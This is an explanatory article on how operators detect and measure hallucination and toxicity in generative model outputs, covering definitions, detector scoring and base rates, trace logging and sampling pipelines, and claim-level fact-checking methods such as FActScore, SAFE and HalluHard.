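# Monitoring generative models for hallucination and toxicity, and checking their outputs with critique and verification passes

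## What hallucination and toxicity mean, and how detectors are scored

Generative models are computer systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The most widely used are large language models, which write text a fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. They power chatbots, search assistants, customer-service desks and programming tools. Companies that operate them monitor the outputs especially for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements, and toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise harmful content.

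A busy service produces far more text than people can read, so software does much of the monitoring. A detector gives each output a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Many systems also have a model criticise or fact-check a draft and then rewrite it. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work concerns text, and all of it depends on someone's decision about what counts as an error.

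### Two tests for a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model had to follow. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls it a faithfulness hallucination when the statement fails a check against a supplied source, such as an article to summarise or documents from a search, and a factuality hallucination when it fails a check against real-world facts.

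A sentence can fail one and pass the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran several summarisers on BBC news articles, including one about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One summary mentioned "the 2016 London mayoral election". The article never gives the year, so "2016" fails the source test. It is also true, and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary had added the same year. (The model went on to rename the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which fails both tests.)

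When a source is wrong, an answer can be true but unfaithful to it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that has to report what the document says should answer "Mars", even though that is false. If it answers "Paris", it is right about the world but unfaithful to the source.

Studies differ on how often unsupported additions are true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark up summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the added content was true and could serve as useful background. The share of true additions probably depends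 on the summariser, since among the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, those pretrained on large bodies of text had the highest share. A detector that checks only against the source will therefore flag some true sentences, and whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the detector is for.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators specify the reference that decides what is true, the part of it that the model could see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Evaluators then label each claim, meaning one checkable statement from a longer output, as true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Because unknown claims don't count, a team that follows this rule will report a lower hallucination rate than a team that counts every unsupported claim, even on identical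 text.

Bang and colleagues would restrict "hallucination" to statements that conflict with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is outdated rather than hallucinating. The distinction helps a developer choose a fix, since teaching a model to decline when unsure does not correct outdated knowledge. It is less useful to an operator, who can rarely search the training data and whose customer gets a wrong answer in both cases, so the broader definition suits monitoring better.

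The definition also requires the model to present the claim as fact. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, a wrong answer that expresses doubt counts as an error but not as a hallucination. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anyone comparing hallucination rates for such models has to say whether the denominator is all questions or only those the model tried to answer.

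### Toxicity and the policy behind it

Toxicity is content that a stated policy defines as abusive, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful, so the label depends on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest, which labelled a picture of a couple embracing unsafe. A company may also run several policies at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tighter limits, including on sexual content, for users the company believes are under 18.

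Ready-made detectors come with their own policy on what counts as harmful. Llama Guard is a guard model, which means it is trained to classify requests or responses as safe or harmful. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares it with Llama 4, a general model from the same family, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often classified targeted insults and profanity as safe, even though the policy defines a category for rude posts. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "Controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

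Raters who share a policy still disagree about how to apply it. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two raters with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 10% of posts toxic. They would agree on 82% of posts by chance, mostly because both call most posts fine. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two raters.

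For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled 158 song segments. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for profanity, where a rater mainly has to recognise a word, but 0.65 for overall toxicity and 0.57 for severity. Much of the disagreement seems to be about severity. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. For 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in its test set, raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", and none chose "normal".

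Annotators sometimes seem to disagree when a loosely worded question has more than one correct answer. When the annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026) reviewed one another's labels, they accepted many of the differences as compatible, and most of the remaining differences came from different readings of the same comment. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) notes that background shapes such readings, using the example of reclaimed slurs, which can be an insult or a greeting depending on who says them. Low agreement on hate speech is common even under detailed guidelines, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026).

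Factual claims are easier to judge only when a rater can look them up, as with a date or a dose. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with the consensus of human raters on financial text. The detector caught 98.9% of overt numerical errors but only 54.3% of unsupported claims that the text implied without stating. Agreement among the human raters on these implied claims was also limited, with a kappa of just 0.45.

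### Monitoring, blocking, critique and verification

A system can check an output in four ways. Monitoring scores the output after the user has read it and gives the operator a rate, an alert or a case to investigate. Blocking scores it before delivery and withholds it if the score is too high, so each false alarm keeps an acceptable answer from a user. A critique pass calls a model again to look for faults in a draft without new evidence. A verification pass checks the draft against retrieved evidence or an external tool, such as a calculator or a database.

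If a draft recommends one drug dose in its first paragraph and a different dose in its second, a critique pass can detect the inconsistency. If both paragraphs give the same wrong dose, a critique pass can check it only against what the critic model learned in training, whereas a verification pass can look up the drug's label.

Real services combine these approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can stop an answer during generation, real-time scanning that blocks unsafe outputs in certain conversations, and continued monitoring after launch. The same detector may be used for both monitoring and blocking, but a false alarm does more harm when it blocks an answer, because the user loses the whole answer, while a monitoring team only spends a minute reading.

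### The error table

However complicated the machinery, detection comes down to a yes-or-no decision. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, work through a case in which a reference document supports three of the four claims in an answer. The support score is 0.75, the operator has demanded 0.85, and the system flags the answer. (Most detectors score suspicion instead of support, and flag high scores.) A stricter threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Setting the flags against the truth gives four cells:

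| | Real error | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hit | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Miss | Correct pass |

Three measures follow.

- Catch rate = hits / (hits + misses). This is the share of real errors that the detector flags, also called recall or sensitivity.
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes). This is the share of acceptable items that the detector flags.
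- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms). This is the share of flags that point to real errors.

Catch rate and false-alarm rate each use only one column of the table. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the ratio of bad to good items.

Researchers often combine precision and catch rate into a single number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is low if either one is low. In *HalluDetect* (2025), a test on a legal chatbot, the existing detector LettuceDetect caught 96.9% of hallucinations at a precision of 30.6%, for an F1 of 0.46. The new HalluDetect system caught 80.6% at a precision of 54.6%, for an F1 of 0.65. Many of LettuceDetect's false alarms were suggestions and questions from the chatbot, which make no claims that could be false. F1 gives precision and catch rate equal weight, which few operators would do, so whether HalluDetect's result is better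 depends on how serious a missed hallucination is.

The area under the ROC curve summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

All these figures also depend on whether the unit being scored is a word, a claim or a whole response. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports one F1 for spotting answers that contain a hallucination and another for locating the unsupported words. Error rates depend on the unit too. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

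### Base rates

The base rate is the share of all items that are real errors. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses, and its detector catches 90% of the errors and falsely flags 5% of the other responses. The table gives the result for two base rates.

| | 1% bad | 20% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Hits | 900 | 18,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable responses | 99,000 | 80,000 |
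| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 81.8% |

At a 1% base rate, 900 real errors arrive mixed in with 4,950 false alarms, and a reviewer who opens a flag finds a real error about one time in seven. The detector has also flagged 5.85% of traffic when 1% was bad, so the raw flag rate needs correcting before anyone reports it as an error rate. At 20% the same detector looks excellent. Writing *c* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

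precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Test sets usually contain a high share of errors, because ten bad items in a thousand would be too few to measure the catch rate well. This makes precision look higher than it would be where errors are rarer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tests a detector that predicts wrong answers from a model's internal activity. The area under its ROC curve is 0.69, and at one threshold it caught 56.9% of wrong answers while flagging 29.7% of right ones. Despite this weak performance, its precision was 85.2%, because the test set had three wrong answers for every right one. Flagging every answer would have given a precision of 75%. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the same detector's precision would be just under 2%.

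Hallucination is far more common than toxicity in live use. In OpenAI's 2025 production figures, the share of responses with a major factual error ranged from 4.8% to 22.0% across four models. The detector in the table would have a precision of about 48% at the lowest rate and 84% at the highest, so the same detector is less precise when the model it checks is more accurate. For toxicity, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. In those 100,000 turns, the same detector would find about eight violations and raise about 5,000 false alarms. For even half its flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly 0.008%. The 8.6 figure is a count of automatic labels, which OpenAI warns may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

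Error rates from hard test prompts do not carry over to live traffic either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) looked at 13 cases in which the live rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half between OpenAI models. Prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them predicted the direction of change in 7 cases, while replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it in 12.

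A real detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate can change when the base rate does, though the arithmetic above holds them fixed. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a detector trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations; it reported too many on question-answering data that had few. Another, trained on summaries with low hallucination rates, reported too few on other data. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that detector rankings also shifted between families of small language models, and it advises operators to test a detector on the model they run.

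## How a monitoring system collects, scores and reports outputs

A monitoring system has to record the response, select it for scoring, run the check and store the result before a score appears on a dashboard. A mistake at any of these steps can distort the reported rate, even if the detector is good.

Take a help-desk assistant that answers developers' questions by searching its company's documentation. A developer asks how many requests a program may send per minute. The search returns a page that gives the limit as 100, and the assistant answers 1,000. (The numbers come from Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from a maker of open-source monitoring software.)

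### Recording the trace

The system first saves a record of each request, called a trace. A trace consists of nested steps called spans. One span covers the whole request, and inside it are separate spans for the search, the model call and any tool calls.

A check against the documentation needs three things from the trace: the question, the context that should contain the answer, and the answer itself. This list comes from Biswas and Vernier's *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, which describes the detector at the monitoring company Datadog. Many traces contain none of the three. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has conventions for generative AI. By default, only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations is captured, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. (Tokens are the word fragments that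 models read and write.) The operator has to switch on the capture of prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. The table is based on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Field | Use in a hallucination check | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the model | Question, and often the evidence | Opt-in |
| Model's output | Claims to check | Opt-in |
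| Retrieved documents | Evidence | Opt-in |
| Tool results | Evidence | Opt-in |
| Name of the model that responded | Comparing versions | Recommended |
| Response ID | Linking a score to its answer | Recommended |

A trace can omit the text of retrieved documents, because the tracing conventions call only for an ID and a relevance score for each one. If someone edits a page after the model answers, a later check that fetches the page will compare the answer with text the model wasn't given. Systems that paste the retrieved text into the model's prompt avoid this problem if they save the full prompt.

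For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace, which allows tighter access controls. Operators can also shorten long messages to save space, but this is risky for a hallucination check because the cut may remove the only sentence that supports a correct answer.

The conventions are still unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 moved all the generative-AI definitions to a separate repository in June 2026, so that the group behind them no longer has to wait for the main release cycle. The new repository had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The database company Greptime (2026) judged in May that the core concepts had settled but that field names and structures might still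 change.

A renamed field can leave a scorer with no input. Zach Groves, an engineer at Datadog, describes teams that believe they are sending traces in the 1.37 format but are sending older or non-standard fields. A team can check for this by opening a few raw traces and looking for the question, evidence and answer.

### Sampling and scoring

The operator samples twice, first choosing which traces to keep and then which of those to score. Software often makes the first choice as the request begins. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at that point, including the type of operation, the provider and the requested model. None of these fields depends on the answer, so a rule based on them can keep all the traffic to one model but cannot favour suspicious answers. The second choice is made after the answer exists, so it can take the content into account.

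Langfuse suggests scoring 5 to 10% of live traffic with a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. A sample that size is enough to track common errors but not rare ones. If 10 responses in 100,000 contain a particular error, a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of including none of them (0.95 to the power of 10), and a 10% sample has a 35% chance.

Langfuse therefore recommends running free checks on all traffic, then sending the judge everything they flag and a sample of the rest. One free check flags answers that cite none of the retrieved sources. Another flags any number in the answer that does not appear in the context, which would catch the 1,000 in the help-desk case. This second check would also flag a correct answer of "6,000 per hour", and it would miss the error if the page gave 1,000 as the limit for another plan.

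Data missing from a trace can be mistaken for hallucinations. When the retrieved text is missing, Langfuse's sample code for the number check treats the context as empty and flags every number in the answer, so a logging fault would appear on the dashboard as a surge in made-up figures. The judge can have the same problem because it receives only the fields on the span it scores. If the search results are on a neighbouring span, it has no evidence until a developer copies them across.

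A judge can also time out or return a verdict that the software cannot read. The system should store either case as a failed check, because counting it as a clean response would lower the reported hallucination rate whenever the judge fails.

### From a score to a reviewed case

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a standard record for a score. The record holds the metric's name, a number, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation, a link to the response and, if the check failed, the type of failure. The label prevents confusion, because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

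The record has no field for the judge model or the version of the judge's prompt, so the operator has to add them. Without those fields, if the hallucination rate doubles on a day when the company updated both the assistant and the judge, nobody can tell which update was responsible. The record should also include the versions of the assistant's prompt and the document collection. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a change to either the model or the collection can alter a system's behaviour overnight. The operator should store the model name returned with the response, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

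The dashboard then turns individual scores into rates, and here the sampling rule matters again. Suppose the free checks flag 2,000 of 100,000 responses, and the judge finds 600 hallucinations among them. The judge also scores 5% of the other 98,000, which is 4,900 responses, and finds 49. Dividing all 649 hallucinations by all 6,900 scored responses gives a rate of 9.4%. But each of the 49 stands for 20 responses in the unflagged traffic, so the better estimate is 600 plus 980 out of 100,000, or 1.6%. (Both figures take the judge's verdicts as correct.)

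A low rate can also mean that data is missing. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Showing the number of scored responses next to the rate lets readers tell the two apart.

An alert rule notifies someone when a rate passes a limit. If the system scores only 25 responses an hour, a single flagged response makes the rate 4%, so a low limit will produce many pointless alerts. The operator also has to decide who receives each alert and how soon. A person should review a wrong drug dose at once, while an unsupported remark in a product description can wait for a weekly review.

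Who should receive an alert also depends on the cause of the error. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a framework from the Canadian bank CIBC, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) recommend diagnosing the cause before choosing a fix, because retraining a model is a poor way to correct outdated data. In the help-desk case, the search found the right page but the model misreported it, so alerting the search team would waste their time.

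Finally, a person reads the answer next to the evidence and decides whether the flag was right. Langfuse uses these decisions to calibrate the judge and to supply reference answers for tests before the next release. The reviewer also has to check that the documentation page is correct. If the company raised the limit to 1,000 last month without updating the page, the assistant's answer was true and the page needs fixing.

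Many organisations leave this last step vague. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that proposals for human oversight often fail to specify who reviews a case, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule the system. If reviewers can't correct the page or change the assistant, they can only confirm that the answer was wrong.

### Blocking an answer or scoring it later

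Langfuse's scores arrive after the user has the answer, so they cannot stop the first developer from reading the wrong limit. Only a check that runs before delivery can do that. The scores can still lead to a fix before more developers ask. The company can also use them to contact the people who received the wrong answer, a use that Biswas and Vernier mention for Datadog's detector.

Such a check is expensive because it has to run on every answer in its scope. *Token-Level Truth*, from the open-source model-serving project vLLM, puts the cost of using GPT-4 as a judge at $0.01 to $0.03 per request and the delay at 2 to 5 seconds. At those prices, judging 100,000 responses costs $1,000 to $3,000, while judging a 5% sample of them costs $50 to $150. Users don't have to wait for a judge that runs in the background, but a blocking check adds the delay to every answer it covers.

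A detector that needs the complete answer adds a second delay. Chat services commonly show an answer while the model is still writing it, but with this kind of detector the user sees nothing until the model has finished. vLLM gives 5 to 30 seconds as a typical time for a model to write a response. For a long answer, this wait may be much longer than the check itself.

A blocking check is also limited to evidence the system already has, such as retrieved documents or tool results. Nobody has yet written a reference answer to compare with a new answer, so Langfuse uses reference answers only in tests before release.

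### HaluGate

vLLM's HaluGate, published in December 2025, is a detector that is fast enough to run before delivery. It replaces the large judge model with three small models that run on ordinary processors, and it takes its evidence from the tool results that are already part of the request. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres, and the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and stands 500 metres tall.

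1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it calls for a fact check. Questions about facts go on to the next stage, while requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip it.
2. A detector reads the tool results, the question and the answer, and gives every token in the answer a score. It joins neighbouring tokens that score above a threshold (0.8 by default) into spans. In the example it marks "1950" and "500 meters".
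3. An explainer compares each span with the tool results. It labels the span a contradiction or an unsupported addition, or it drops the flag if the evidence supports the span after all. Both spans in the example are contradictions, which get the highest severity.

The operator chooses whether HaluGate blocks the answer, inserts a warning into it, attaches a warning for other software to read, or only logs the result. If a question needs a fact check but no tool returned any evidence, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified.

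All the performance figures are the developers' own. vLLM reports these delays in milliseconds:

| Step | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | 12 | 28 |
| Extracting tool results | 1 | 3 |
| Token-level detector | 45 | 89 |
| Explainer | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 162 |

The detector slows down as the evidence gets longer. It takes about 125 milliseconds for a context of 4,000 tokens and about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens, which is more than twice the 162 milliseconds in the table. An operator whose assistant reads long documents should expect delays closer to 365 milliseconds.

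vLLM also reports that the first classifier brings a 72.2% efficiency gain in workloads where about 35% of prompts need no fact check. It gives no derivation, and the number is hard to reproduce. Skipping 35% of prompts saves 35% of the detector runs, and the classifier itself takes time on every prompt. With 4,000-token contexts, the average time per request would fall from 125 milliseconds to 12 + 0.65 × 125, or about 93, which is a saving of roughly 25%. With 16,000-token contexts the saving would be about 32%. To reach 72.2%, the skipped prompts would need far longer contexts than the others.

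Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. On its own, the token-level detector has an F1 of 59%, and vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false alarms. The explainer can remove some of those false alarms but cannot recover the misses, because it only checks spans the detector has already marked. HaluGate as a whole can therefore catch little more than half of the hallucinations in the answers it checks, and vLLM publishes no catch rate for the three stages together.

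The first classifier also causes the system to miss some hallucinations. It classified 96.4% of validation prompts correctly, but any factual question it misclassifies goes unchecked. It also skips code by design, although an invented programming function is a standard example of a hallucination. In a programming assistant, the system would therefore skip much of the traffic that most needs checking.

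### How Langfuse and Datadog prompt their judges

Langfuse and Datadog both use a large language model as the judge, which is slower but needs no specially trained detector. In Langfuse's sample prompt for tests before release, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and the generated answer. It must list every factual claim that contradicts the reference or goes beyond it, then give a yes-or-no verdict. For live traffic, Langfuse's ready-made judge uses the recorded question and context instead of a reference answer.

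The list is there because a judge that grades a whole answer at once can overlook one invented detail in an otherwise correct text. Langfuse prefers a yes-or-no verdict to a five-point scale because one invented claim is a failure however good the rest is, and because readers of a scale have to guess what a 3 means. However, the sample code takes the score from the verdict and the explanation from the list without comparing the two. If the judge lists an unsupported claim but answers "no" when asked whether the response contains a hallucination, the dashboard will count the response as clean.

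Datadog uses ordinary code to decide whether to flag an answer. Biswas and Vernier describe a judge that fills in a form with one entry for each disagreement between the context and the answer. Each entry quotes the relevant passage from both texts and labels the disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. The quotes tie the judge's findings to the text and show a reviewer where to look. If the two passages turn out to match, the judge can withdraw the entry by labeling it "agreement". The code flags the answer if the form contains a kind of disagreement the customer has chosen to count.

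The form takes two model calls to complete. In the first, the judge reasons freely, and the prompt encourages it to criticise its own conclusions and consider several readings. In the second, a smaller model copies the result into a fixed format. Datadog separates reasoning from formatting because software usually enforces a format by ruling out every token that would break it, which can make the model's reasoning worse.

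The prompt also labels the context "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer", so that the judge treats the context as authoritative. This suits an assistant that must answer from its documents, but it also makes the judge unlikely to detect that a document is out of date.

Teams should check that these tools use terms the same way before combining their results. The Langfuse term for an answer that contradicts its source is "intrinsic" hallucination, while the vLLM term is "extrinsic".

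### Reports from users

Users can report bad answers through a thumbs-down button, a complaint form or a message to support. These reports can concern any response, including those the sampling rule left out, and they require no model calls. However, they are biased towards errors that users notice.

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers, of which 200 are obviously wrong, such as a broken link, and 800 are plausible. Users notice half of the obvious errors and 5% of the plausible ones, and report 10% of the errors they notice. The company receives 10 reports of obvious errors and 4 of plausible ones. Obvious errors make up 71% of the reports but only 20% of the wrong answers, so a team that prioritizes errors by number of reports would work on the less common kind.

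Plausible errors are often more harmful because people act on them. The developer who reads "1,000 requests per minute" has no reason to complain until the program fails, and by then may not connect the failure with the answer. According to vLLM, users trust an answer more when they can see that the assistant consulted a tool, even if the assistant misreported the result.

The number of user reports is a poor estimate of the error rate. Users sometimes report correct answers they disliked, such as a refusal to give a refund. The number also depends on how easy reporting is, so moving the thumbs-down button can change it while the error rate stays the same.

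Individual user reports can still reveal errors that the detector missed, once a reviewer confirms them. Such errors are hard to find any other way without paying people to read unflagged responses. The operator needs the original trace to investigate, so the system should keep traces for at least as long as users typically take to complain.

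## Checking claims against a source or the web

Many hallucination checks compare an answer with a supplied source or pages from a web search. Most split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and combine the verdicts. Each step can introduce errors.

### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a library's assistant answers questions about local history from a small archive. (The example is made up.) A visitor asks about a lighthouse, and the assistant replies:

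> Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. Anna Reid designed it and the harbour wall. It lost its last keeper in 1984. It is the tallest lighthouse on the coast and well worth a visit.

A correct check would produce five claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the archive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871 | It opened in 1871 | Supported |
| Anna Reid designed Harrow Point lighthouse | Anna Reid designed it | Supported |
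| Anna Reid designed the harbour wall | Her brother Thomas designed it | Contradicted |
| Harrow Point lighthouse lost its last keeper in 1984 | The last keeper left in 1986 | Contradicted |
| Harrow Point lighthouse is the tallest on the coast | No heights | Undetermined |

Two of the five claims have support, so the answer scores 40%.

That score depends on how the software splits the text. If it keeps "Anna Reid designed it and the harbour wall" as one claim, the claim fails and the score drops to one in four. If it counts "well worth a visit" as a claim, the score is two in six, because no document can support that claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as checkable facts can penalise a model unfairly in the same way. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detection tests, concludes that scores based on different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

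Each claim then has to make sense on its own, because the search will not use the rest of the paragraph. For example, "It lost its last keeper in 1984" comes after a mention of the harbour wall. If the software replaces "it" with "the harbour wall", the archive has nothing on the subject, and a false claim comes back as undetermined. Adding context to each claim makes such mix-ups less likely, but can introduce things that were not in the answer. *TriQua* (2026) compares splitting programs on both counts. VeriScore produced the most self-contained claims, but the original text supported a smaller share of them.

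The search can make a false claim look supported, for example by returning a page about a neighbouring lighthouse whose keeper did leave in 1984. It can also make a true claim look unsupported if it misses the page about the 1871 opening.

A model can wrongly judge a claim even when it compares the claim with the right passage. If the passage contains "Thomas Reid designed the harbour wall", a model that relies on overlapping words would accept the claim that Anna Reid designed it, because only one word differs.

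The last step combines the verdicts. One option is to score an answer by its share of supported claims, but padding raises that score. Adding ten obvious truths, such as that the lighthouse has a lamp, would raise it from 40% to 80% and leave all three bad claims in place. An operator can instead flag any answer with at least one bad claim, though long answers will then be flagged more often than short ones of the same quality. The operator also needs a rule for claims that the documents do not mention, such as the one about height. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts them as unfaithful, the same as contradicted claims, while the definition from Liu and colleagues does not count them.

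### FActScore and SAFE

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this approach to long answers in 2023 with FActScore. Their method splits a biography into short facts, checks each fact against Wikipedia, and calculates the share with support:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average over its answers. *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, an online summary of the field, puts the error of the automated version of this score at under 2% compared with human judgement. This error in the overall score can be small even if the checker gets many claims wrong, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. The automated score is therefore good enough for comparing two models, but an operator who wants to remove a false sentence from one answer needs accuracy on each claim.

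SAFE, from 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a model writes five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether they support the claim. According to the same summary, SAFE was right in 76% of its disagreements with crowdworkers and cost a twentieth as much as they did.

SAFE reads only the snippets returned by the search engine, not the full pages. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim about a review article in particle physics. The full article supported the claim, but SAFE rejected it because the snippets described the review only in general terms. An ambiguous phrase in a snippet can also seem to support a false claim.

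### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues therefore built a checker that reads full texts. They used it in HalluHard, a test published in February 2026 with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. For every subject except programming, the checker works as follows:

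1. A model extracts the claims that come with a citation.
2. A planning model writes a search query and receives five results. It then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it refines the query and searches again, up to five searches in all.
3. At each search, the system can open the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. It cuts the texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
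5. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, gives two verdicts. One is on whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and the other is on whether the source supports the claim. If the judge cannot decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is a fail. One such claim was that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes because SimpleQA exists, but the claim fails because SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time.

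In the legal version, the judge must fail a citation if any detail is wrong, and must treat a source that supports only part of a claim as not supporting it. A blocked or broken web page does not count as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for some of the models.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
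| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The averages mix two units. The first three columns give the share of claims that are hallucinations, while the programming column gives the share of answers that contain an invented package, installation command or function. Fan and colleagues judge code as a whole because a function defined in the answer would look invented if the checker searched for it alone.

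Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, though Opus did slightly worse on programming with search than without it. GPT-5.2 thinking also did slightly worse with search on legal questions.

These rates are much higher than an operator should expect on ordinary traffic. The questions are deliberately obscure, with half of the research questions coming from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models also date from late 2025. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on a test by the company Vectara in October 2026. In that test, models summarise a document they are given, which is a much easier task.

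### How far to trust the HalluHard judge

To test the checker, two postgraduate students extracted and judged more than 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions, which took them about 10 hours. The checker extracted all 120 claims that both students had found, plus seven valid ones that at least one of them had missed, and it wrongly extracted one. The table shows how often the verdicts agreed, with the automatic checkers compared against the students' consensus.

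| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge and students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge disagreed with the students on whether a source supports a claim about one time in eight, compared with about one time in thirteen among the students themselves. The judge's lead over the OpenAI model is three or four claims, too few to show that it is better, but it cost only about a third as much. Agreement rates also don't show the direction of the errors, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate remain unknown.

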